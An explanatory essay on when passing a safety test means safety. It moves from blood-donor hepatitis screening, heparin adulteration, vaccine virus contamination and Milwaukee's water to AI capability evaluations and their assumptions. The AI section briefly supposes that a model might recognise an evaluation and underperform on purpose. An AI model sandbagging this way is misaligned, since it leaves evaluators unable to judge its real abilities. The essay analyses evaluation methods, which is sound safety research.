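Suppose 1,000 people give blood, 10 of them carry an unidentified virus, and a proxy test detects 40 per cent of infected donors but also wrongly flags 3 per cent of uninfected ones. The test would exclude 4 of the 10 infected donors and about 30 of the 990 uninfected ones. The other 6 infected donations would go to patients.

Only 4 of the 34 rejected donors are infected, a positive predictive value of about 12 per cent. The donations that pass are only a little safer than before, with 6 in 966 infected (0.62 per cent), compared with 1 per cent without the test. A patient who needs 13 units would have a 12 per cent chance of receiving at least one infected unit without screening and about an 8 per cent chance with it.

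If only 1 donor in 1,000 is infected and the test is as accurate as before, it still rejects about 30 healthy donors but has less than an even chance of catching the infected one. Over many such groups, the blood bank would turn away about 75 healthy donors for each infected donor it caught, compared with 7 or 8 in the first case. Countries with different infection rates could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to act on the same American evidence.

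### The argument over adopting the markers

Alter and colleagues estimated that ALT screening might prevent 90,000 cases of hepatitis a year in the United States. It would add about $20 million to the annual cost of blood and lose more than 90,000 units. That is about $220 and one unit of blood for each case prevented, which seems little for avoiding a disease that can become chronic. But blood was already scarce, and the number of cases prevented was a prediction from observational data. Alter and colleagues thought the benefit would remain in some doubt until a randomised trial confirmed it. They also worried about telling donors that something might be wrong with their livers without being able to say what it was.

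Some doctors were already impatient. A *Lancet* editorial, *Screening of Blood Donors for Non-A Non-B Hepatitis* (1981), complained that British transfusion specialists seemed to have been "mesmerised by this one virus", meaning hepatitis B. In an expert forum, *Based on your analysis of the benefits and costs of routine donor screening for ALT/GPT* (1983), one contributor wanted either an immediate randomised study or a fixed date for starting routine tests. The contributor argued that it was unfair to keep postponing the decision in the hope that a specific test would soon arrive.

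American blood banks adopted the markers from about 1986, but Britain and Canada did not. The British objection was partly that the American results might not apply. *Surrogate Testing for Non A Non B Hepatitis*, a 1987 letter to the *Lancet*, asked whether post-transfusion hepatitis was as common or as serious in the UK, and whether excluding donors would reduce it now that people at risk of HIV were being asked not to give blood. The letter estimated that testing would cost its writers' own centre at least £254,000 a year, before counting lost donors.

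The Infected Blood Inquiry, a public inquiry that reported in 2024, examined infections from British blood and blood products. According to its chronology of the dispute, one advisory committee put off any recommendation on ALT until a multi-centre study was complete.

Some of the data supported the doubts about proxy testing. In *Relation between donor transaminase and recipient hepatitis non-A, non-B in Sweden*, Widell, Sundstrom and colleagues (1988) reported 14 cases of non-A, non-B hepatitis among 742 recipients, while 8.8 per cent of donors had an ALT above the normal limit. In *Low incidence of non-A, non-B post-transfusion hepatitis in London*, Barbara, Aloysius and colleagues followed 387 surgical patients for at least three months and found one case, an incidence of about 0.26 per cent.

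But the London results appeared in 1991, when a specific test already existed, so they could not have justified the earlier years of waiting. Even a low rate means many infections across a whole country. The Scottish National Blood Transfusion Service later told the Infected Blood Inquiry that, on balance, surrogate testing should have been introduced.

### The Canadian trial

Canada refused to adopt the markers, which made a randomised trial possible. *Posttransfusion Hepatitis* (Blajchman et al., 1995) describes the trial, which enrolled 4,588 patients between 1988 and 1992. The investigators gave 2,311 of them only blood that was negative for both markers, gave the other 2,277 blood without that restriction, and followed everyone for six months.

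In a Canadian trial, withholding blood that tested positive for proxy markers reduced hepatitis of all kinds by 40 per cent and hepatitis C by 70 per cent. Canada began testing donors directly for hepatitis C partway through the trial, so the markers' performance can be compared with and without a specific test. Before direct testing, there were 20.2 cases of hepatitis per 1,000 patients in the group given unrestricted blood and 5.0 per 1,000 in the group for which marker-positive blood was withheld. For hepatitis C alone, the rates were 12.6 and zero. After direct testing began, the overall rates were 8.6 and 6.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

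The early results look much better than the American predictions and may overstate the benefit. The rate of 12.6 per 1,000 represents fewer than 30 patients, and the p-value for the hepatitis C comparison was 0.06, so a gap that large would arise by chance about 6 times in 100 even if screening did nothing. The markers probably did not stop every infection. However, the direction of the effect agrees with the observational studies, and random assignment rules out the main objection to those studies, that patients who received marker-positive blood might have differed in other ways.

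The trial began very late, in the year researchers found the virus. A similar study begun in 1983, as the forum contributor wanted, could have reported while blood banks were still deciding.

### Checking the markers against the virus

Once researchers could test for antibodies to hepatitis C, they could check frozen samples and count the infected donors that the markers had missed. In 1989 Alter and colleagues reported that the two markers would have detected roughly half of the antibody-positive donors who had transmitted hepatitis to patients in the study. Only 33 per cent of the positive donors tested had raised ALT, while 54 per cent had anti-HBc. These figures suggest that many donors failed both tests, in which case using both would have detected far fewer donors than the two percentages added together.

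Stevens, Taylor and colleagues tested stored samples from New York volunteers who had given blood in 1985 and 1986 (*Epidemiology of Hepatitis C Virus*, 1990). Between 0.9 and 1.4 per cent had the antibody, close to the rate in the invented example above. The researchers judged the two markers "partially effective" at preventing transfusion hepatitis.

Engle and colleagues (2014) retested even older blood samples, from 66 patients who had heart surgery in the 1960s, before screening. The patients had received an average of 20 units of blood each, mostly from paid donors. Thirty of them had laboratory evidence of hepatitis, and hepatitis C was the main cause.

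### Why blood banks dropped ALT

Once a specific test was in place, ALT screening caught very few additional infected donors and kept rejecting healthy ones. Most Western countries stopped it for this reason, according to *Hepatitis B Virus Blood Screening* (Candotti and Laperche, 2018). The United States stopped in the 2000s. Some Asian countries kept ALT screening but made it less strict, partly because they were short of blood. South Korea raised its limit from 65 to 101 IU per litre.

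Ali, Moiz and Moatter (2012), in *Evaluation of elevated alanine aminotransferase and hepatitis B virus DNA in healthy seronegative blood donors*, found that a hospital in Pakistan had discarded 621 blood products in a year because of ALT alone, at a cost of $39,123. They looked for hepatitis B DNA in 200 donors who had passed every other test, about half of them with very high ALT, and found none. The hospital then stopped using ALT. The DNA result is good evidence that ALT added little protection against hepatitis B there, but it can't show whether the test would have caught a virus that nobody had identified.

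That possibility is the best argument for keeping a proxy test once a targeted one is available, but the Canadian trial gives it little support. Some patients still developed hepatitis after hepatitis C screening began, and withholding marker-positive blood made no clear difference to how many did.

Several countries, including the United States, France and Germany, kept anti-HBc testing because it can identify donors who still carry hepatitis B at levels other tests miss. It is once again used as a test for hepatitis B rather than as a proxy. Blood banks can't use it where hepatitis B is common, because they would have to reject from 8 to more than 50 per cent of donors.

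To protect against unknown viruses, many European countries now rely partly on treating donated blood. Some methods add a chemical to platelets and expose them to ultraviolet light, which damages the DNA or RNA of any organisms present. Kim and Ko expect such methods to reduce infections considerably, though the methods add cost and must not spoil the blood product.

### The patients supplied the answer

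Testing donors alone could not show whether ALT or anti-HBc worked as proxy tests. A blood bank could count how many donors had raised ALT, but it learned which donations were dangerous only when researchers followed the patients who received them. The planners of the four-city study prepared for this from the start. *Transfusion-Transmitted Viruses Interim Analysis of Hepatitis Among Transfused and Nontransfused Patients* (Kahn, Gitnick and colleagues, 1978) lists among the study's aims a comparison group of patients who had blood set aside for them but never needed it, to show how often hepatitis appeared without a transfusion. The planners also intended to store samples from every donor and patient.

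Follow-up of this kind is a safeguard for any product released with an unidentified hazard, but it finds only the harms that investigators measure. The transfusion studies used ALT both to screen donors and to decide which patients had fallen ill, so a virus that harmed some other organ could have gone undetected in both. HIV also spread through transfusions before donor testing began in 1985. Because it can take years to cause serious illness, six to nine months of liver tests would probably not have revealed it.

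## Why do tests for named agents pass contaminated products?

The simplest reason is that the tests don't include the contaminant. The LAL test, for example, detects endotoxin but misses other pyrogens. Once people know about an agent, they can add a test for it. A readout can also stop correlating with safety, which is harder to notice because the results look as good as before.

### Heparin and the clotting test

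Manufacturers extract heparin, a blood thinner used in heart surgery and dialysis, mostly from pig intestines. Quality control used to depend largely on a test that compared a batch's effect on clotting with that of a known control. According to *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin*, this approach relied on the assumption that a contaminated batch would be less potent and therefore fail. The test measured the drug itself, so it checked purity only if that assumption held.

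An activity test can catch inert fillers because they lower the batch's activity. Suppose pure heparin has 110 units of activity per milligram and a batch needs 100 to pass (the figures are invented). If someone replaces 30 per cent of the heparin with chalk, the activity falls to 77 and the batch fails. But if the replacement also slows clotting and has 80 units of activity per milligram, it adds 24 units, which brings the total to 101, and the batch passes.

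In late 2007, some American patients who had just received heparin developed swollen faces, racing hearts and dangerously low blood pressure. In January 2008, a children's hospital in Missouri reported a group of these reactions among its dialysis patients. Investigators linked these and similar cases elsewhere to heparin sold by Baxter. Several laboratories then examined the suspect batches with methods that show what a sample contains, regardless of its effect on clotting.

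One of these was nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). In a strong magnetic field, a sample's hydrogen atoms absorb radio waves at frequencies that depend on the chemical structure around them. Any reasonably abundant substance adds peaks to the result, even if nobody is looking for it. The suspect heparin had a peak that pure heparin lacks. In 2008 Guerrini and colleagues identified the source as oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, and confirmed the structure by making the compound and comparing it with the contaminant.

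The same year, Kishimoto and colleagues showed how the contaminant could cause the reactions. In human plasma, it activated an enzyme that leads to the production of bradykinin, a substance that widens blood vessels. *The effect of increasing the sulfation level of chondroitin sulfate* describes experiments in which the contaminant sharply lowered blood pressure in rats and pigs, and a drug that blocks bradykinin's receptor prevented the drop. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, at least in those animals.

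*Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* reports more than 100 deaths in North America alone, while *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* gives 81 deaths and 785 reports of serious reactions. The second article also describes a Brazilian hospital where the contaminant made up about 5 per cent of some heparin, yet no patient reacted. In laboratory tests, this material could not activate the enzyme, perhaps because it had lost some of its sulfate in transport or storage.

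Most patients elsewhere had no noticeable reaction either. *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery* (Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues, 2014) says that millions of Americans probably received contaminated heparin. *Complement C1 Esterase Inhibitor Levels Linked to Infections* infers from the small number of reported reactions that some patients must have been especially susceptible. A trial of the contaminated drug in a few hundred people might therefore have found nothing wrong.

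### Products shaped to pass a test

Chondroitin sulfate, a common ingredient of joint supplements that comes from animal cartilage, normally has about one sulfate group on each repeating unit of its chain. The compound in the heparin had four, so someone must have added the others chemically. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* reports finding such compounds in both crude heparin and the finished drug, and concludes that someone deliberately added them early in production. The motive was probably money, since chondroitin is much cheaper than heparin, which a pig disease in China had made scarce.

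We can only infer that the culprit chose this compound because it would pass the clotting test, since nobody has publicly established who did it. Ordinary chondroitin sulfate would have been even cheaper, and the main benefit of adding sulfates was to make the product behave more like heparin. But a supplier could have arrived at the same compound without understanding the test, by offering buyers several cheap mixtures and continuing with whichever one they accepted.

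In 2008, Chinese dairies estimated the protein in milk by measuring its nitrogen. Suppliers who had watered down their milk hid this by adding melamine, an industrial chemical that is two-thirds nitrogen by weight, compared with about one-sixth for protein. Nearly 300,000 infants fell ill, and at least six died.

A test's past record is a poor guide to whether it will catch deliberate adulteration. Accidental contaminants have no reason to resemble the drug, so a potency test may catch many of them if there is enough to dilute the drug, but an adulterator looks for substances that will pass. The US pharmacopoeia responded to the heparin deaths by adding NMR and later replacing the clotting test with one more specific to heparin's action. These changes make the same adulteration much harder, but the contaminants in crude heparin varied in structure, so a test for one compound could still miss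 a closely related one.

### A pig virus in a rotavirus vaccine

Rotarix is a live oral vaccine that protects infants against severe diarrhoea caused by rotavirus. GlaxoSmithKline grows the vaccine virus in animal cells, and other viruses can get in with the cells or with the animal products used to grow them. Rotarix had passed the required tests for stray viruses, but in 2010 Victoria and colleagues unexpectedly found genetic material from a pig virus in it while trying out new detection methods on licensed vaccines. *A Multi-Center, Qualitative Assessment of Pediatrician and Maternal Perspectives on Rotavirus Vaccines* reports that the sequence covered the virus's whole genome and was 98 per cent identical to porcine circovirus type 1.

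The contamination started in the cells used to make the Rotarix vaccine. It most likely came from pig trypsin, an enzyme used to grow them, according to *Porcine circovirus type 1 was undetected in vaccine but could be cultured*. The virus in Rotarix was infectious. A rival vaccine, Merck's RotaTeq, also contained circovirus DNA but no intact virus.

On 22 March 2010 the FDA advised doctors to stop using Rotarix temporarily, although it had no evidence of a safety risk. In May, after consulting its vaccine advisers, it told them they could resume. Neither type of circovirus is known to make people ill, and 5 per cent of stool samples from American adults contained circovirus DNA, probably because they had eaten pork. Stopping vaccination also carried a risk. Before the current vaccines, rotavirus killed about 500,000 young children a year, according to *Serologic response to porcine circovirus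 type 1 (PCV1) in infants*.

### Sequencing everything in the sample

Targeted tests of pig-derived ingredients look for only some of the viruses a pig can carry. This incomplete list was only part of the problem, because the main required tests were broad. In the cell test, technicians put the product on several kinds of cells and watch for damage, often for four weeks. They also check whether red blood cells clump or stick to the culture. In the animal test, they inject the product into mice, guinea pigs or fertilised hens' eggs and watch for illness. Both are proxy tests, and circovirus can grow in cells without visibly damaging them.

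Untargeted sequencing can detect a virus even if it causes no damage or illness. Technicians extract the DNA and RNA from a sample, copy the RNA into DNA, and sequence millions of fragments. Software removes the production cells' sequences and compares the rest with a database of virus genomes. This can reveal a previously unknown virus if part of its genome resembles a known one. FDA scientists found a new rhabdovirus this way in an insect cell line used to make biological products. A virus unlike any in the database might go unrecognised, and sequencing could not have detected the heparin contaminant, because it has no DNA or RNA.

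Sequencing can identify an agent without showing that it is harmful, which is the opposite of a proxy test's weakness. Doctors studying transfusion hepatitis knew of an illness but had not identified the virus. The FDA now had a virus's genome and needed to find out whether the virus could cause illness. Sequencing may also detect fragments of dead virus, so laboratories have to follow up a positive result by checking for infectious virus.

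### What the required virus tests can find

Researchers can measure a test's sensitivity by planting a known hazard and checking whether the test detects it, as AI researchers do when they train a hidden behaviour into a model. In *Systematic evaluation of in vitro and in vivo adventitious virus assays*, Gombold, Karakasidis and colleagues (2014) prepared stocks of 16 viruses and tested them at a series of dilutions. The cell tests detected all 16, although one virus required special conditions and rubella showed up only at relatively high doses.

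The animal tests detected 6 of the 11 viruses they were tried on. Four of the six were detected only at doses at least ten times the dose that infects half of exposed cell cultures. Animals were more sensitive than cells for only two viruses, influenza and vesicular stomatitis virus.

The cell tests' perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Gombold and colleagues had measured the strength of most of their virus stocks by growing them in cells. They were therefore largely testing viruses that already grew well in cells. A cell test can detect every virus in such a panel and still miss one in a product, as circovirus shows.

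Industry records also count against the animal test. *Historical evaluation of the in vivo adventitious virus test* (Barone, Keumurian and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 20 companies that had run more than 10,000 of these tests since 2000, using more than 84,000 animals and eggs. Of the 24 positive results, 21 were false alarms, and cell tests also detected the contaminants behind the other three. Investigating a false alarm often took one to three months, and in one case more than a year.

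Many of the survey's authors work for drug makers or testing companies with a commercial interest in replacing the animal test. Three real contaminations are also too few to estimate the test's sensitivity reliably. But at least two samples that passed the animal test later turned out to contain a virus, which is hard to reconcile with the test's role as a backup.

More recently, in *Evaluation of high-throughput sequencing for replacing the conventional adventitious virus detection assays*, Chin, Tsou and colleagues (2025) added respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) and a reovirus to fluid from a hamster cell culture and compared all three methods on it. Sequencing and the cell tests found both viruses. The animal tests found only the reovirus, and only in newborn mice.

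Sequencing was not always the most sensitive method. The best laboratory needed about 14,000 copies of the reovirus genome per millilitre to detect it by sequencing, whereas cell tests detected it at the lowest level tried, about 14 copies. This makes sense because a virus multiplies in a cell culture, while sequencing detects only what is already in the sample. The choice of the two viruses also favoured the older tests. Chin and colleagues left out circovirus because they knew the cell and animal tests would not detect it.

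### What regulators now accept

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, revised its guideline on virus safety in November 2023. Khan, Mallet and colleagues (2025) explain in *Report of the fourth conference on next-generation sequencing (NGS) for adventitious virus* that, under the revision, manufacturers should use both broad and specific tests on their cell banks. They may replace the animal tests with untargeted sequencing, and supplement or replace the cell tests with it, without comparing the methods side by side.

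They still have to show that their sequencing works, usually by adding known viruses to the material. In 2024, WHO established a reference panel of seven viruses for this purpose, including porcine circovirus.

Feavers and colleagues report that participants at a WHO consultation in February 2025 also supported aligning WHO's draft guideline with ICH on replacing animal virus tests with molecular ones. They rejected a proposal to use animals to confirm a positive molecular result. WHO's expert committee recommended the finished document, *Guidelines on the replacement or removal of animal tests* (2025), for adoption that October.

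Twelve of the 16 regulators that answered a WHO questionnaire in 2024 accepted sequencing as an alternative, while those of India, Japan, South Korea and South Africa did not. The European drug industry's federation is more cautious than ICH about giving up cell tests. *Selection and Characterization of Cell Line–Virus Pairs for Sensitive Viral Detection Assays* still calls cell tests the gold standard and notes that molecular methods may not show whether a virus is infectious.

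### Milwaukee's water

Water companies can't routinely test for every germ that makes people ill, so they test for indicator bacteria, usually coliforms. This group includes *E. coli* and is common in the guts of people and animals, so finding it suggests that sewage or manure has reached the water and may have brought disease with it. Most coliforms are harmless, and people use the test result to judge whether harmful organisms might be present.

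In March 1993 the parasite *Cryptosporidium*, which causes watery diarrhoea, got through the filters at one of Milwaukee's two water treatment plants. *A Bibliometric and Trend Analysis on the Water-Related Risk Assessment Studies* puts the number of people infected at 403,000. *Costs of Illness in the 1993 Waterborne Cryptosporidium Outbreak, Milwaukee, Wisconsin* (Corso, Kramer and colleagues, 2003) estimated the cost in medical care and lost work at $96.2 million. Most people recovered, but the infection can kill those with weak immune systems. Hoxie and colleagues found that death certificates listed it for 4 residents in the two years before the outbreak and for 54 in the two years after, most of whom had AIDS.

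The treated water met the bacterial standards of the time. Chlorine at 1 milligram per litre kills *E. coli* in less than a minute, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that it takes about ten days to kill *Cryptosporidium*. The parasite travels through water in a tough-walled form called an oocyst.

Suppose a lake contains 1,000 coliforms for every parasite oocyst. A high coliform count in the untreated water then suggests that the parasite is present. Chlorination kills nearly all the coliforms but hardly any oocysts, so a count of zero afterwards shows only that the chlorine worked. The plant depended on its filters to remove the parasite, and the coliform test could not reveal that they had failed because the chlorine killed the bacteria that passed through them. Finding no indicator in treated water is evidence that the harmful agent is absent only if the indicator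 survives treatment at least as well as the agent does.

The cloudiness of Milwaukee's water was a cruder measurement but contained more information. In *The Elderly and Waterborne Cryptosporidium Infection*, Naumova, Egorov and colleagues (2003) compared it with older people's hospital visits for stomach illness. During the outbreak, the visits followed changes in cloudiness by five or six days, which fits the parasite's incubation period. However, they did this analysis after the event. *Dose-response relationships for environmentally mediated infectious disease transmission models* notes that cloudiness is generally a poor guide to germs, but a better one when the same event increases both.

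Coliform tests can also give false alarms. *Water Microbiology. Bacterial Pathogens and Water* describes a study of Wisconsin paper mills in which up to 90 per cent of the apparent faecal coliforms in treated wastewater were *Klebsiella*, bacteria that had come from the wood and multiplied in the water.

Milwaukee's officials learned of the outbreak when many people missed work and school. Laboratories found the parasite in patients' stool samples on 7 April, and the city told residents to boil their water. It closed the plant two days later, about two and a half weeks after the filters failed. Doctors had known since 1976 that *Cryptosporidium* infected people, and it had caused an outbreak in Swindon, England, in 1989, but the routine test could not detect it.

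### Why name the agent at all?

A pass on a targeted test is good evidence about the agent it tests for. Concluding that the whole product is safe requires a further assumption, such as that any contaminant would weaken heparin or that chlorine kills parasites as readily as coliforms. People can rely on such an assumption successfully for decades without checking it.

Even so, targeted tests are usually much better at finding the agent they are designed to detect. Chin and colleagues' sequencing experiment allows an unusually direct comparison because each of the three laboratories ran both a targeted and an untargeted search on its data. In two of them, the targeted search generally detected the planted viruses at about a tenth of the concentration that the untargeted search needed. An untargeted search needs a stricter threshold for accepting a match because it compares the data with so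 many viruses.

Once the agent is named, people also know what to fix. Khan and colleagues describe an industry survey of 21 viral contaminations in drug manufacturing. In three of them, a PCR test, which copies and detects a chosen genetic sequence, stopped the virus from spreading to later stages of production. Companies had mostly developed their PCR tests while investigating a contamination, once they knew which virus to look for.

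In Milwaukee, officials who knew only that the water was making people ill might have added more chlorine, which would have done little to the parasite responsible. Once laboratories had identified *Cryptosporidium*, officials could tell residents that boiling the water would kill it, and could concentrate on the filters. The city later added ozone treatment, which works much better against *Cryptosporidium* than chlorine does.

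## How does an AI capability evaluation work, and what must hold for a pass to mean safety?

An AI capability evaluation starts from a named danger, just as a PCR test starts from a chosen genetic sequence. Evaluators give the model safe tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, and the model passes if it does badly at them.

### From a danger to a decision

Anthropic tests each new Claude model for its potential to help with chemical and biological weapons. After choosing a danger like this, evaluators write a threat model, which sets out who would use the system, for what, and which obstacle it would remove. Anthropic uses two thresholds for these weapons. According to its release of Claude Mythos 5.1, a model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model reaches the CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons,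 if it can functionally replace rare experts. The two thresholds need different tests because a beginner mostly needs clear instructions and help with mistakes, while a well-funded team would want original ideas and sound judgement.

Next, the evaluators choose the stand-in tasks. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes several, including trials of how much the model helped people with acquiring a bioweapon, long virology problems, virology questions with images, attempts to evade DNA-order screening, and probing by experts.

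The evaluators then try to bring out the model's best performance, a step called elicitation. They can improve the prompts, give the model software tools, allow more attempts, or use a version with less safety training so that they don't mistake a refusal for an inability. Finally, they compare the results with the threshold and decide what protections the model needs, or whether to release it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. The main reason for not treating it as CB-2 was that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in that model.

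Comparison saves work and is reasonable when two models are alike. But if the evaluators overlooked something in the earlier model, they will probably overlook it again in every model they judge by comparison. Anthropic had judged Claude Opus 5 in much the same way. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepts that reasoning but complains that the autonomy tests have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between current models, which leaves Anthropic relying on "vibes".

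A pass also depends on the threshold, which the developer sets. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons among the changes to the company's policy.

Outside testers provide a partial check. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's own AI research. It had ten working days of access to the model and used five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text. METR states that it did not set out to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds or to assess the model's alignment. Its findings therefore support Anthropic's conclusion about AI research but not its conclusion about weapons, which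 METR did not test.

### Covering the important dangers

Barnett and Thiergart identify three assumptions that must hold for a pass to mean that an existing model is safe. The first is that the threat models cover all the relevant ways the system could cause harm. One important route that nobody considered would make this false.

They think evaluators might be able to justify the assumption for misuse by people, since they would only have to find the routes that malicious people could find. Even that becomes difficult if those people work for a government with large resources. They see much less hope of justifying it for AI systems acting on their own, because a system may notice routes that no human has. Anthropic treats the assumption as something to argue for. "Threat modeling is sufficient" is one of the eight claims that make up the case in the misalignment part of its risk report.

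Repeating the same tests can't rule out a danger they don't detect. Suppose evaluators test for ten dangers, and the model may also have an eleventh dangerous ability that they haven't thought of. Running each test a thousand more times makes the ten scores more precise. But if the eleventh ability doesn't affect those scores, they will look the same whether or not the model has it. Someone who thought there was a 5 per cent chance of such an ability before the extra runs should still think so afterwards.

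The one exception is that low scores across a broad set of tasks are mildly reassuring about unlisted dangers too. Many abilities improve together, so a model that does badly at almost everything is less likely to be very good at something nobody tested. This helps least with the most capable models, because they score highly on most tasks.

Evaluators need other evidence to judge whether the list of dangers is complete. They could borrow a method that ecologists use to count animals, which estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two independent samples. Suppose two teams each list 20 dangers without consulting each other, and 10 appear on both lists. The first team found half of the second team's dangers, which suggests that each team found about half of the total. The total would then be about 40, of which the two teams together have found 30. The estimate will be too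 low if the teams have read the same papers, because they will share ideas and blind spots. It also leaves out any danger that neither team could have imagined.

### Written tests and laboratory work

Barnett and Thiergart's second assumption is that a model that fails the stand-in task will also fail the dangerous one, which is false if the model can do the dangerous task another way. For misuse, evaluators may be able to rule out other ways if they understand the subject as well as the attackers do. An autonomous system is harder to assess because it might use methods that no human would.

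Biology provides some evidence on how well performance on stand-in tasks predicts performance on real ones. In 2025 Götting and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of difficult questions about problems in laboratory work. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions chosen to match their own specialities.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models this strong help beginners with laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and the latest chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet alone.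 The chatbots ran without the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous questions.

The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core steps were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from judged whether it met the standard.

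Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The chatbots made no detectable difference on this measure.

Other results were more favourable to the chatbots. In the chatbot group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner on average. When Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, the chatbot group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that chatbot access multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling of the success rate.

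The trial was also less informative than planned. Its designers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the chatbot group to finish. So few finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and some tasks were simpler than in real life. On the other hand, developers have since released much stronger models. The result does not contradict Anthropic's judgement that Opus 5.5, released more than a year later, could help a beginner.

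The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the three companies whose chatbots the participants used, helped fund the trial. It had a representative on the advisory board, but Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design.

Several things could explain the gap between the written test scores and the lab results. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. The chatbots often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Four in ten people in the chatbot group never uploaded a picture for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone do it.

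A pass depends on one direction of the stand-in assumption, that a model with a low score on a written test could not give much real-world help. The trial did not test this, because Hong and colleagues chose models for their strong scores. To check it, researchers would have to give beginners models that score badly and find out whether those models help anyway. The trial does suggest that a high written score is not sufficient for large real-world help, at least to beginners. Relying on written tests would then lead to some false alarms, and developers might restrict a model more than necessary.

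That claim could fail. A system that watched a beginner through a phone camera and corrected their technique might be very useful in a laboratory without knowing much virology. It would score low on the written test, and the low score would count as a pass.

### Bringing out the model's best

The third assumption is that the evaluators elicited the model's abilities well enough. It is false if a better prompt, tool or training method would have brought out an ability they missed.

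The tools and procedures that support a model, known as scaffolding, can greatly change its test results. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart's companion paper, describes a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of one kind of software vulnerability. With new scaffolding from another project, the same model exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. Anyone relying on the original figure would have thought the model nearly harmless at this task.

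Test results therefore give only a lower bound on a model's abilities. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task might still learn the missing parts from information a user supplies.

How good the elicitation has to be depends on the threat. For misuse, evaluators only need to do better than the attackers. They have an advantage because they can use a version without safety training or train the model further on the dangerous skill, while the public can only send it monitored requests. That advantage disappears if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that define it), so whether a pass means safety from misuse depends on the company's computer security.

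If a system acts on its own, evaluators would need to draw out close to its best possible performance, since it might use its abilities better than they can. It might also recognise the test and underperform on purpose. Further training on examples of an ability may make the system show it, but people can't supply examples of an attack that no human has invented.

### Predicting the next model

Developers also use evaluations to decide whether it is safe to train a stronger model. Evaluators look for precursors, milder abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. For example, basic programming will probably come before the ability to write complicated code with a backdoor. If a model has none of the precursors, the developer assumes it is safe to continue training for a while.

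Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind this practice:

| Assumption | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| Threat models cover the dangers of the next model | The next model can cause harm in a way that nobody considered |
| Stand-in tasks measure the precursors | A model fails the tasks but has the precursor ability |
| Dangerous abilities require the precursors | A model acquires the dangerous ability by another path |
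| Elicitation brings out the precursors | Evaluators use weak prompts or tools and miss an ability that is there |
| The gap between precursor and danger is long enough | Both appear together, or both appear between two rounds of testing |
| Evaluators track everything that improves models | They follow computing power but miss better data or algorithms |
| Forecasts are accurate | Evaluators misjudge how much a change in training will improve the model |

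Barnett and Thiergart consider the fifth especially hard to defend, because nobody has a method for predicting whether there will be a gap or how large it will be. The sixth looks the most manageable, since developers know what goes into their models and a regulator could require them to report it honestly. Evaluators could support the seventh with a record of successful predictions, but none existed when Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024. They doubted there would be enough generations of models to build one before the dangerous models arrived.

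### How far the estimate can lag behind

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, mathematically modeled how late a warning might come. They place all dangers on a single severity scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in their examples. An AI system has a true level on this scale that nobody can observe directly, and the level rises as developers improve the system. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which any of their tests detects danger.

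The model has no false positives, so the estimate can never exceed the true level. It will usually be lower, because tests sometimes miss what is there. A function r(y), the detection rate, describes how good the tests are at each level y. The estimate stays at or below y only if every test between y and the true level misses, and the probability of this is

P(estimate ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrating from y up to the true level.

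If the detection rate is a constant k, the probability that the tests have missed a system d levels above a danger threshold is exp(−kd). Once the system is well above zero on the scale, the estimate falls short of its true level by about 1/k on average. (The paper calls this error positive, but its own formula, which subtracts the true level from the estimate, makes it negative.)

In one example, the threshold is at level 5, and danger rises by one level per time step until it reaches 10. With a detection rate of 2, the estimate is about half a level too low, and the tests detect the crossing about half a step late on average. With a rate of 0.5, the estimate is about two levels too low, the average delay is about 1.5 steps, and there is an 8 per cent chance that the tests never detect the crossing.

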